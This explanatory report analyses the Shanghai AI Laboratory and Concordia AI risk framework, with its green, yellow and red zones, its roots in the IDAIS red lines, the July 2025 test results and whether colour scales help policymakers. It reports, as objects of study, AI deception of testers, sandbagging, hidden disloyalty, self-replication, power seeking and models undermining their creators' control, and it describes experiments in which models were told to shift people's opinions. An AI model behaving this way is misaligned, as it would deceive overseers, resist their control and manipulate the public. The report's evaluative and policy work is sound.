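# Green, Yellow and Red Zones for Communicating Frontier AI Risk to Policymakers

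## What are the three zones, and where did the red lines come from?

The green, yellow and red zones sort artificial intelligence models by the severity of the risks they pose, and each zone has a rule for what the developer should do next. The zones are part of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("the Framework"), which two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, published in July 2025 and revised in July 2026. The Framework treats a red line as an intolerable outcome or threshold, and a yellow line as an early warning that a model is moving towards the red line. A model that has crossed neither line is green, one that has crossed only the yellow line is yellow, and one that has crossed the red line is red. Each kind of risk is rated separately, so the same model can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for manipulation.

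Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ("the 2025 report"), a companion study of 18 models, summarizes the rules for each zone. A developer may deploy a green model routinely but must keep monitoring it. For a yellow model, the developer must strengthen mitigations and control deployment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, explains that in the Framework's second version these measures include checking who the users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers run it. For a red model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough for the model to leave the red zone.

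Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which change as developers release new ones. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one common kind, the model has to break into a practice server and find a hidden string of text. A risk threshold is the level at which a finding requires someone to act. Established safety fields define risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger particular mitigations. This is more practical because testers can measure a model's skill at a task far more easily than the probability of a catastrophe.

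Shanghai AI Laboratory is a nonprofit research institute that also trains its own models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a key state-backed lab. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and Brian Tse is its founder and chief executive. Their first audience was model developers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the Shanghai conference where the Framework appeared, quotes the laboratory's description of the Framework as a guideline for general-purpose AI developers on managing severe risks. Policymakers can read the colours too, but the procedure was not designed around a decision that a minister or regulator has to take.

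The Framework is voluntary. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, class it as self-governance, unlike binding Chinese rules such as the 2023 Interim Measures. Those require providers of public-facing generative AI that can sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Companies elsewhere have written similar documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says several developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks since 2023, and that these define risk tiers and thresholds differently. A yellow zone in one framework may therefore have no equivalent in another.

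### The Beijing statement

When the phrase "red line" entered this field, it meant something stronger than a voluntary guideline. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that issue joint statements. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and its participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. It produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The scientists said the list was not exhaustive. The last column of the table below matches each item to the nearest of the seven risk areas that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested sixteen months later.

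| Red line in the Beijing statement | What it forbids | Nearest area in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, including by creating new systems as able as itself or abler | Self-replication; uncontrolled AI research and development |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power and influence unduly | No area of its own |
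| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Biological and chemical risks |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm | Cyber offense |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines | Strategic deception and scheming |

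The five red lines restrict different kinds of things. Three concern ability, so a system could cross them without having done any damage. The line on power seeking concerns conduct, and the one on weapons concerns how much a system adds to what people can already do. Enforcing the other lines depends on the one on deception, since a clean test result means little if the model can deceive its testers. None of the five sets a numerical threshold, and whoever applies them has to judge what words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean.

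The scientists asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also asked for investment in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and in automated evaluation under human oversight. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The last two were a demanding standard in 2024, when developers had a poor understanding of how their own systems worked internally.

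The proposal made states responsible for enforcement. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. New multilateral institutions would have enforcement powers. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI, the research organisation whose Safe AI Forum project hosted the meeting. The officials' enthusiasm is weak evidence of policy, especially when reported by the host.

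### What the later dialogues changed

Six months later, in Venice, the group discussed how to enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, also from FAR.AI, describes a plan under which national safety authorities would require a high-confidence safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, before a developer deployed any model above specified capability thresholds. Independent auditors would check these cases. Governments would also agree in advance on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans, and researchers would look for ways to let one state verify another's claims. Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, listed early-warning thresholds among the session topics. So by September 2024 these scientists were discussing a signal that would come before a red line, although the Beijing list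 had no such stage.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 ended just before the conference at which the Framework appeared. Its signatories asked for global red lines that were "verifiable" and "behavioral", which shifts the emphasis from what systems could do to what they do. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the Shanghai statement, as Concordia AI pointed out, described some existing systems as already showing the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

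In London in 2026, the scientists focused on people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse soon after. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covered systems that attack autonomously, but not a person with modest skills who attacks with a model's help. The London signatories asked states to coordinate against this kind of misuse.

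### From a prohibition to a threshold

Brian Tse brought the Beijing lines to governments within about two months, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. Tse told the ministers' session that the world urgently needed consensus on red lines, which he described as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". He offered the five Beijing lines as one source. Another was the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at the first summit in the series in 2023, which raised concern about large-scale disinformation.

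Tse then described three pillars. Countries would define red lines together. An international network of testers would watch continuously for early-warning indicators that a model anywhere was nearing a line. Crossing a threshold would trigger a response set in advance, such as further safety research, assurances and human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe. The Framework likewise has a red line, then a yellow line, then a rule for each zone. Its structure is closer to this speech than to the Beijing statement, but the speech was about shared international protocols, while the Framework leaves the checks to each developer.

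The other strand is the laboratory's own "AI-45° Law", the principle that capability and safety should advance together, so that a graph of one against the other would climb at 45 degrees. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, and the laboratory's researchers think safety currently lags far behind capability. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the idea in July 2024 and suggested yellow and red lines to go with it. A year later, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, praised it as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety.

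The written version, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), explicitly credits IDAIS, lists its five red lines and places them in the lower right of the graph, where capability far exceeds safety. Yang and colleagues add a "Yellow Line", which they present as a complement to the responsible scaling policies of Anthropic, the American developer, which tie stricter safeguards to rising capability. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while one above it would need more rigorous assurance. The paper therefore includes red and yellow lines and graded duties, but it does not name any coloured zones.

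The three zones date from July 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute a three-tier classification to the first version of the Framework, and the 2025 report, issued the same month, defines the green, yellow and red zones and the action for each. The report credits the Framework for the method behind its lines and the AI-45° Law for guidance. The documents therefore link the Beijing red lines to the zones in two steps, from IDAIS to the AI-45° Law paper by Yang and colleagues, and from that paper to the 2025 report. The Framework itself very likely took its red lines from IDAIS, but this is an inference from the paper, Tse's speech in Seoul, and the fact that Tse and scientists from the laboratory signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the week the Framework was released. The yellow line and the practice of tying duties to capability owe at least as much to company policies like Anthropic's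 as to IDAIS.

### One phrase, two meanings

Four of the five Beijing lines have a clear counterpart among the laboratory's test areas. The fifth, power seeking, no longer has a separate heading. The Beijing line on "weapons of mass destruction" included nuclear weapons, but the laboratory's counterpart covers only biology and chemistry. The laboratory added collusion between AI agents, as well as persuasion and manipulation, which is close to the worry about disinformation that Tse had raised in Seoul.

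The bigger change is in what a red line does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, all of which rule out some acts whatever the expected benefit. The Beijing scientists used the phrase in this sense, as do the backers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later public campaign. The scientists wanted governments to prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breached a line. Under the Framework, the developer compares its own findings with a threshold and, if the model is over it, pauses until the risk comes down. The three zones have no equivalent of registration, the international audit, the market sanction or the outside party whom a developer would have to convince.

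The Framework also uses "red line" ambiguously. The 2025 report describes a red line as an "intolerable threshold" in one place and an "unacceptable outcome" in another. An outcome is an event in the world, while a threshold is a value to compare test results with. The biological red line that Zhang and colleagues quote, lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, is an outcome, but its evaluations include question sets about biology. The Framework's E-T-C analysis, which describes a threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that enables it, is supposed to connect the two.

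Under the Framework, a headline that no model has crossed a red line means that an assessor, who may be the developer, ran a set of tests and judged that the results fell short of thresholds it had adopted voluntarily. A policymaker who knows the Beijing statement could easily misread the headline as meaning that developers had satisfied regulators, with evidence open to challenge, that their systems would stay within an international prohibition.

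The yellow line is still an improvement on the Beijing list. A prohibition alone has no stage between permitted and forbidden, so a regulator relying on one might learn of a problem only after a system had breached it. An early-warning line gives developers and governments some time to act, provided it is far enough from the red line.

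## How does a model get its colour, and what did the first tests show?

An assessor using the Framework starts with a threat and ends with a rule about release. E-T-C analysis divides the threat into environment, source and capability. The laboratory's web page on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four sources. Misuse risks come from malicious people, and loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operating errors or the model's misjudgements, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

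One of Shanghai AI Lab's hacking tests illustrates the three parts. The environment is an isolated practice computer with standard security tools and internet access. The source is a partly skilled attacker who uses the model to work faster and more precisely. The capability is knowledge of cybersecurity, combined with reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In another of the lab's tests, the source is an AI agent that attacks with minimal human guidance, so the capability must also include long-range planning and getting past active defences.

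From there, the procedure has five steps:

1. The assessor uses E-T-C analysis to describe how a model could contribute to severe harm.
2. The assessor identifies the unacceptable outcome, which becomes the red line. For cyber offense, this is an AI system that can cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks.
3. The assessor picks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, such as a model that makes a partly skilled attacker much more effective. This becomes the yellow line.
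4. Testers run evaluations that stand in for the scenario and compare the results with a threshold.
5. The comparison puts the model in a zone, and the developer follows the rule for that zone.

### Where the lines are numbers and where they are judgements

Shanghai AI Lab expressed the yellow lines for cyber offense, biology, chemistry and persuasion as numbers. Its testers converted each result into a "safety score", where higher means safer. In the hacking tests, this score is the failure rate, so a model that solves a quarter of the exercises scores 0.75. A score below the line triggers the early warning.

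The yellow lines for cyber risk are 0.6 on CyBench, a set of forty professional-level hacking exercises, and 0.5 on PACEbench, the laboratory's own set of simulated attacks. Of the PACEbench score, 30% is for exploiting single known flaws, 20% for attacking groups of machines, some of which may not be vulnerable, 20% for completing a multi-stage attack, and 30% for getting past defences. The PACEbench line is rather late for an early warning, because a model that earned full marks in the first two categories and none in the others would score exactly 0.5, which does not cross it.

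The laboratory derived these numbers from its own results and presented them as preliminary. It therefore set the pass mark after it knew the scores, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The red lines in these areas have no equivalent numerical thresholds. In cyber offense, the laboratory considered existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test for the red line properly, and it wanted cybersecurity professionals to take part in the final judgement. In persuasion, the red line is severe or autonomous mass manipulation, which the laboratory could not fully assess with single conversations. The laboratory therefore relied on its own judgement when it reported that no model was red in either area.

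### The results of July 2025

The 18 models in the 2025 report came from seven developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Thirteen were open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, and five were proprietary. The laboratory chose small and large models and successive versions from the same families. It also compared standard models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The evaluation closed on 10 July 2025. The seven risk areas cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risks, but not accidents.

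No model was red in any area. The other results were as follows.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Colours in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Solving hacking exercises and carrying out simulated attacks | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, skill at troubleshooting biological laboratory work, and refusal of dangerous requests | Most models possibly yellow |
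| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through conversation | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
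| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating in fraud | No colour |

Collusion has no colour because the laboratory classes it as a systemic risk, which the laboratory could not assess using only the relationship between a model's capability and its risk.

The models were rated green for cyber offense. DeepSeek-R1 had the best CyBench result, at 25%, while a yellow rating required more than 40%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to yellow on PACEbench, scoring 41.7% against a line of 50%. No model completed the multi-stage attack or got past a properly configured firewall. In the abstract, the laboratory stated only that no model had crossed a yellow line, but in its detailed discussion it wrote that it could not rule out that frontier models already had. It recommended stronger safeguards for models near the lines. It also noticed that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyber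 offense, persuasion and collusion.

As the table shows, the laboratory defined the risk of uncontrolled AI research and development as hidden disloyalty during development. The green rating for this risk therefore does not measure how well a model can automate AI research.

In one of the deception tests, the testers asked a neutral question to establish what the model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to its stated belief in 93.5% of the cases that the testers could score, and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.2%. To test for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the testers told each model to hit a target score on 200 exam-style questions, often lower than it could achieve. This measures whether a model can underperform on request, which is weaker evidence of scheming than underperformance that nobody asked for.

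Shanghai AI Lab's summary table uses a finer scale, with six steps under the three colours. Uncontrolled AI research and development is on the first step, both cyber tests are on the second, and persuasion is on the third. Cyber offense was therefore one step away from persuasion's yellow rating, but the green label alone doesn't show this. Each rating covers all the models together, so the table doesn't show which ones are closest to the next colour.

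### Persuasion, the clearest yellow

For the persuasion test, the laboratory recruited 8,913 people and assigned each three topics, such as whether to ban disposable plastics or expand nuclear energy. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 and then discussed the topic with a model that presented itself as a helpful assistant. The testers had instructed the model to move the person towards the opposite view. After more than five turns, participants rated their agreement again. The testers counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so a person who went from 1 to 2 counted as persuaded despite still disagreeing strongly.

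The yellow line is a success rate of 60%, which corresponds to a safety score of 0.4. Shanghai AI Lab based it on its own results, not on how often human persuaders succeed. In the published results with human participants, only one of the nine models crossed the line. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63.1% of its conversations, which gave it a safety score of 0.369 and made it yellow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed just on the green side, with a success rate of 58.3% and a score of 0.417. The other seven models had success rates from 41.1% to 57.4%.

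Most of the yellow ratings came from experiments in which the models tried to persuade another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini. On the same topics, eight of ten models had success rates above 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 93.7%. The testers also had models try to steer o4-mini's vote on policy proposals. They tested some models both with and without reasoning, and 20 of the 23 resulting versions had success rates above 60%.

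The voting experiment has a complication, however. Its safety score uses a different formula, which allows for a baseline success rate of 50%:

safety score = (1 − success rate) ÷ (1 − 0.5)

On this scale, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 80%, and only nine of the 23 versions exceeded that. The number of yellow models therefore depends heavily on whether the line is a 60% success rate, as the laboratory stated, or a safety score of 0.4.

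The laboratory found that AI "voters" were much easier to persuade than people, with an average success rate of 76% for the AI voters and 51% for people, and it cautioned against using AI voters as direct substitutes for humans. These results are good evidence that models can influence other AI agents. Most policymakers, however, would read a yellow rating for persuasion as a statement about influence on the public, and the evidence for that is one model slightly over a provisional line.

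### Biology, the unresolved case

Shanghai AI Lab had human baselines for biology but still could not settle on a colour. Two of its benchmarks, BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, measure how well a model finds and fixes mistakes in laboratory procedures. Human experts scored 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and 79.0% on ProtocolQA, which gives error rates of 61.6% and 21.0%. The lab used the average of these error rates, 41.3%, as the yellow line. A model with a lower average error rate does better than the experts overall.

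OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to leaving the green zone, staying inside it by less than four percentage points. It scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, better than the experts, and 64.8% on ProtocolQA, worse than the experts, for an average error rate of about 45%. The laboratory did not find this reassuring, because it had made little effort to draw out the models' best performance. It suggested that with more effort the models might already have crossed the line.

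A separate yellow line covers hazardous biological knowledge. Here the safety score is the average of four figures: a model's error rates on two knowledge and reasoning tests, and its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. The table shows how the line and o4-mini's score are calculated.

| Component | Value used for the yellow line | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the main knowledge test | 39.5% (human experts) | 12.3% |
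| Error rate on the reasoning test | 20% (assumed expert level) | 9.0% |
| Refusals, explicitly harmful questions | 80% (minimum) | 100% |
| Refusals, more sophisticated requests | 80% (minimum) | 74.8% |
| Average | About 55% | About 49% |

Since 49% is below 55%, o4-mini crossed the line, even though it refused every request in one of the two sets. The same calculation puts 16 of the 18 models over the line. The two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, both refused most of the dangerous requests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also had the lowest score on the main knowledge test.

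By its own calculations, the laboratory could have called most models yellow for biological knowledge, but it concluded only that it could not rule out that rating. The benchmarks may exaggerate the danger. In earlier studies, models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of the questions in a set that includes the main knowledge test. But the laboratory may also have underestimated the danger, because it lacked access to more hazardous private test sets and had not tried hard to elicit the models' best performance. It ran no trials to measure how much a model helps a person.

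The verdict for chemistry was the same, although the models refused less often. On one set of harmful questions, about half the models refused fewer than one in ten. The three zones have no rule for a model that is "possibly yellow", so a developer has to choose between the green and yellow rules. The laboratory leaned towards caution and suggested that current models might need stronger safeguards.

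### What has changed since

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of its report in February 2026, covering 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It updated five areas: cyber offense, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The areas it did not update were biology and chemistry, and collusion. PACEbench grew from 15 scenarios to 32. The new persuasion tests again used AI models as the targets, and the lab found that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. It found that if just 1–5% of a model's training examples were flawed, the model could become dishonest in unrelated areas. Much of the new work concerns remedies, such as a training method that reduced opinion shifts by up to 62%.

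The colours are less prominent in this version. The 2025 summary table had a column for the risk zone, but the 2026 table does not. On the laboratory's website, the *Safety Report* for version 1.5 uses four severity levels, from low to critical, and marks results as "Pass" or "Monitor". Policymakers cannot tell from either summary whether the newer models have changed colour.

The Framework itself has kept its lines and zones. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0, published in July 2026, has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It specifies red lines for cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Many of its rules assume that the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor how people use it and withdraw it. The developer can't do any of this once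 people have downloaded an open-weight model, and 13 of the 18 models in the 2025 report were open-weight.

Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, addressed this gap in November 2026 with a companion framework. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes those risks worse. The framework keeps the red and yellow lines, but developers should set the triggers at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for proprietary ones. They should also judge a model by what it could do after further training by a well-resourced group, since such a group could remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

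The companion framework adds societal resilience to E-T-C analysis as a fourth dimension, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Strong cybersecurity and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA count towards it. A model crosses a threshold when the risk from the other three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four together, without a separate test for each. The same model could therefore be green in a well-prepared country and yellow in another, although anyone in either country could download it. This makes the colour a more realistic measure of risk, but harder for an outsider to check.

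The rules for each zone change too. A developer may release a green model's weights in full if the risk would remain acceptable even with the safeguards removed. The developer of a yellow model should restrict or stage its release. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when it let vetted security partners test the model before wider access and publication of the weights. A developer must still hold back a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its release, nobody can recall it, so the response has to come from the platforms that host it and from others who use or defend against it.

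AI cyber capability has also advanced well beyond the results of July 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. In 2023, models could manage only apprentice-level work. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The green rating for cyber offense applies to 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier, and policymakers should not extend it to the models of late 2026.

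## Do colours help policymakers decide?

The Framework has a rule for the developer of a yellow model, but none for a minister or regulator who reads about it. They still have to decide whether to act, for example by asking for more tests, keeping the model out of government offices or changing the law.

### The case for the zones

The simplest argument for colours is that they are quick to understand. A minister with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting can take in "green for cyberattacks, yellow for persuasion", but probably not the scores behind those labels. Colour names are also easy to translate, so officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington could discuss a yellow model without first agreeing on what "substantial assistance" means in each language. However, they might still understand the threshold for yellow differently. Both arguments rest on common sense rather than evidence from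 AI policy.

A stronger argument is that the zones tie a finding to an action agreed in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue this about thresholds in general. They favour "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits to particular safety measures before it knows whether a model will need them, and they think the Framework links the measurement of capabilities directly to emergency planning. Agreeing in advance helps mostly because a developer with a release date has a reason to find a test result tolerable once it comes in, whereas before the tests nobody knows which model will cross a line or how much a delay will cost.

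The yellow line also gives warning before a model reaches the worst threshold. This may matter more to governments than to developers, because a legislature may need years to pass a law, while a company can halt a release in a day. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also provides for early warning. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when they will reach it, so that the authorities can plan.

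### Nine years of a coloured terrorism scale

In March 2002, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the national threat of terrorism as green, blue, yellow, orange or red. *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a local guide from the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security, says each colour was supposed to reflect both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, and to trigger specific actions by federal, state and local government. At green, for example, federal departments were to rehearse their plans, train their staff and check buildings for weaknesses, according to *Security Advisory*, a notice from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. On paper, the system had the same basic design as the zones, with a rule for each colour.

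The US terror alert level started at yellow and never went lower. The government raised the whole country to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for about three months in total. After that it raised the level only for particular places or industries, such as financial firms in New York and Washington in 2004. It used red once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from Britain. Commercial aviation then stayed at orange until the system ended.

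A task force reviewed the system in 2009. Its co-chair, Fran Townsend, said members felt that the level went up but did not necessarily have a system for coming down, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Incentives probably made this worse, because an official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would be blamed, while one who left it at yellow risked very little. The task force wanted to shift the burden of justification to anyone who wished to keep the level raised. Even so, it proposed "guarded", the second-lowest level, as the new normal, because it thought the country would always have to remain vigilant.

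By then even the council was unsure which colour applied. One member believed New York, Washington and most other big cities had been orange since the 2001 attacks. William Webster, the chair, thought most of the country was yellow and only aviation was orange.

Changes of colour often gave officials little to act on. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that federal agencies and states generally received neither specific threat information nor guidance on what to do when the level rose from yellow to orange. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 16 of the 24 federal agencies GAO surveyed had heard about raised levels from the media before hearing from homeland security officials. Agencies also told GAO that going from yellow to orange barely changed their practices, because they kept security high all the time. A rule attached to a colour therefore achieves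 little if it is too general to follow or if people already do what it requires.

The public got even less from the colours. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that they had taught Americans to be "scared, not prepared" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson Applauds Decision to End Color Coded Alert System*, 2011). Schneier similarly argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread without giving people anything to do.

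The task force judged that the scale had worked poorly for the general public but reasonably well for first responders, who had a fairly clear idea of what each level required of them, although this took constant effort on both sides. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes the task force on a "disturbing lack of public confidence". These were the panel's judgements, and it did not measure how people responded. Its members split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other graded scale. They agreed that any scale that was kept would need major reform, and they recommended three levels instead of five, alerts aimed at specific regions or industries, and practical steps for the public to take.

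The government dropped the colours in April 2011. Under the replacement, each alert would summarize the threat, describe what the authorities were doing, list steps people could take and give an end date (Department of Homeland Security, *The New National Terrorism Advisory System*, 2011). This fixed most of the faults the task force had found but created another. The government would issue an alert only when it had information about a specific or credible threat, and Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, described the new system as silent since its inception. By contrast, a scale that always shows a colour at least obliges someone to keep assessing the risk.

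AI developers are in roughly the position of the first responders, because the Framework gives them a duty for each colour and they know their own models well. Policymakers are closer to the public, since they see the colour but have no instructions to go with it. To make the zones useful to them, someone would have to write rules for what policymakers should do at each colour. For example, a yellow rating might oblige a regulator to request the full test results within a month.

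The zones could also get stuck on one colour, as the terrorism scale did. The Framework has a way out of the red zone, but most models were already yellow for persuasion in July 2025, and developers keep releasing more capable ones. If nearly every new model is yellow, policymakers can't use the colour to decide which ones need attention.

### What experiments have found

The terrorism scale is a single case, and poor intelligence-sharing, rather than colour, caused much of its trouble. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of a display better, but the most relevant ones concern floods rather than AI.

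Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested grids that show the likelihood of a risk on one axis and its impact on the other. They randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to see hypothetical flood risks either on one of three kinds of grid or in a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen the most. Those with a standard grid averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with the text averaged 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with a grid whose cells grew larger as the risk increased did beat the text group, but only slightly, averaging 7.75.

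In another experiment, with 1,273 new participants, the researchers changed the labels on the scales. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before, and all the participants were told so. Some saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second group scored an average of 10.39 out of 18, against 7.61 for the first, by far the largest effect in either experiment. When the researchers included some easier questions, the standard grid also did better than text this time, with an average of 13.99 correct answers out of 24 against 12.90.

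A graphic display can help people a little, but showing them how far apart the levels are helps much more. The words "green", "yellow" and "red" do not show that distance. Sutherland and colleagues did not vary colour, and they measured accuracy rather than speed, so their results don't show whether a colour is quicker to grasp. Their participants were also members of the public, not officials with advisers.

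In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of colour in two randomised studies. Participants chose between ways of reducing a risk and said how much they would pay for a reduction. They tended to favour changes that moved a risk into a different colour, even when this was not the better option. The effect did not appear consistently in every analysis, and the researchers called their evidence preliminary. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet about this research, Sutherland and Protopopescu note that highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias and are also the most likely to use such displays.

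The persuasion tests show how this could mislead readers. Suppose a developer could cut one model's success rate at changing opinions from 61% to 59%, or another's from 94% to 70%. With the yellow line at 60%, only the first change would turn a model green, so a policymaker who counted colour changes would reward the much smaller improvement.

The pull towards the next colour can help or mislead, depending on what the colours are for. Proto and colleagues suggest leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people without bias, but they think it may suit displays that tell people when they must act. The zones do this for developers, whose duties change at the line between zones. The pull is useful to developers if the line is in the right place, though the laboratory called its own lines preliminary. But it distorts the picture for a policymaker who wants to know how large a risk is.

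### Demand for a scale, and evidence of its use

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, which the zones might help to provide. Zhang and colleagues quote this and try to fit safety policies like the Framework into China's existing procedure for emergencies. Its four phases are preparing for an emergency, watching for early signs of one, responding and rebuilding. Developers would prepare by announcing their tests, thresholds and planned safeguards, then watch for early signs by repeating the tests at set intervals. The researchers compare these steps to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such safety policies compulsory for frontier developers and require evaluations for catastrophic risks.

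Their proposal is advice to the state, and the state's own grading works differently. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework calls for grading risks by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and then matching measures to the grade. The same model could therefore pose a greater risk in a hospital than in a video game, or with a hundred million users than with a thousand. The laboratory's zones do not take the number of users into account. TC260's approach is probably closer to what a regulator needs, since regulators often control particular services and uses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the committee's earlier framework used the same three criteria, so it appears to have kept its own method after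 the zones came out.

Other Chinese grades apply to events. Official guidelines for generative AI emergencies, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into four levels of severity. These levels help people respond to harm but don't show which model might cause it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute affiliated with the government, has come closer to rating models, although its findings are not regulatory decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2025 it rated two of fifteen code-writing models as high risk, and that one concern was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code.

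Some campaigners want governments to set the limits themselves. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Governments could meet this demand for prohibitions without adopting a yellow zone.

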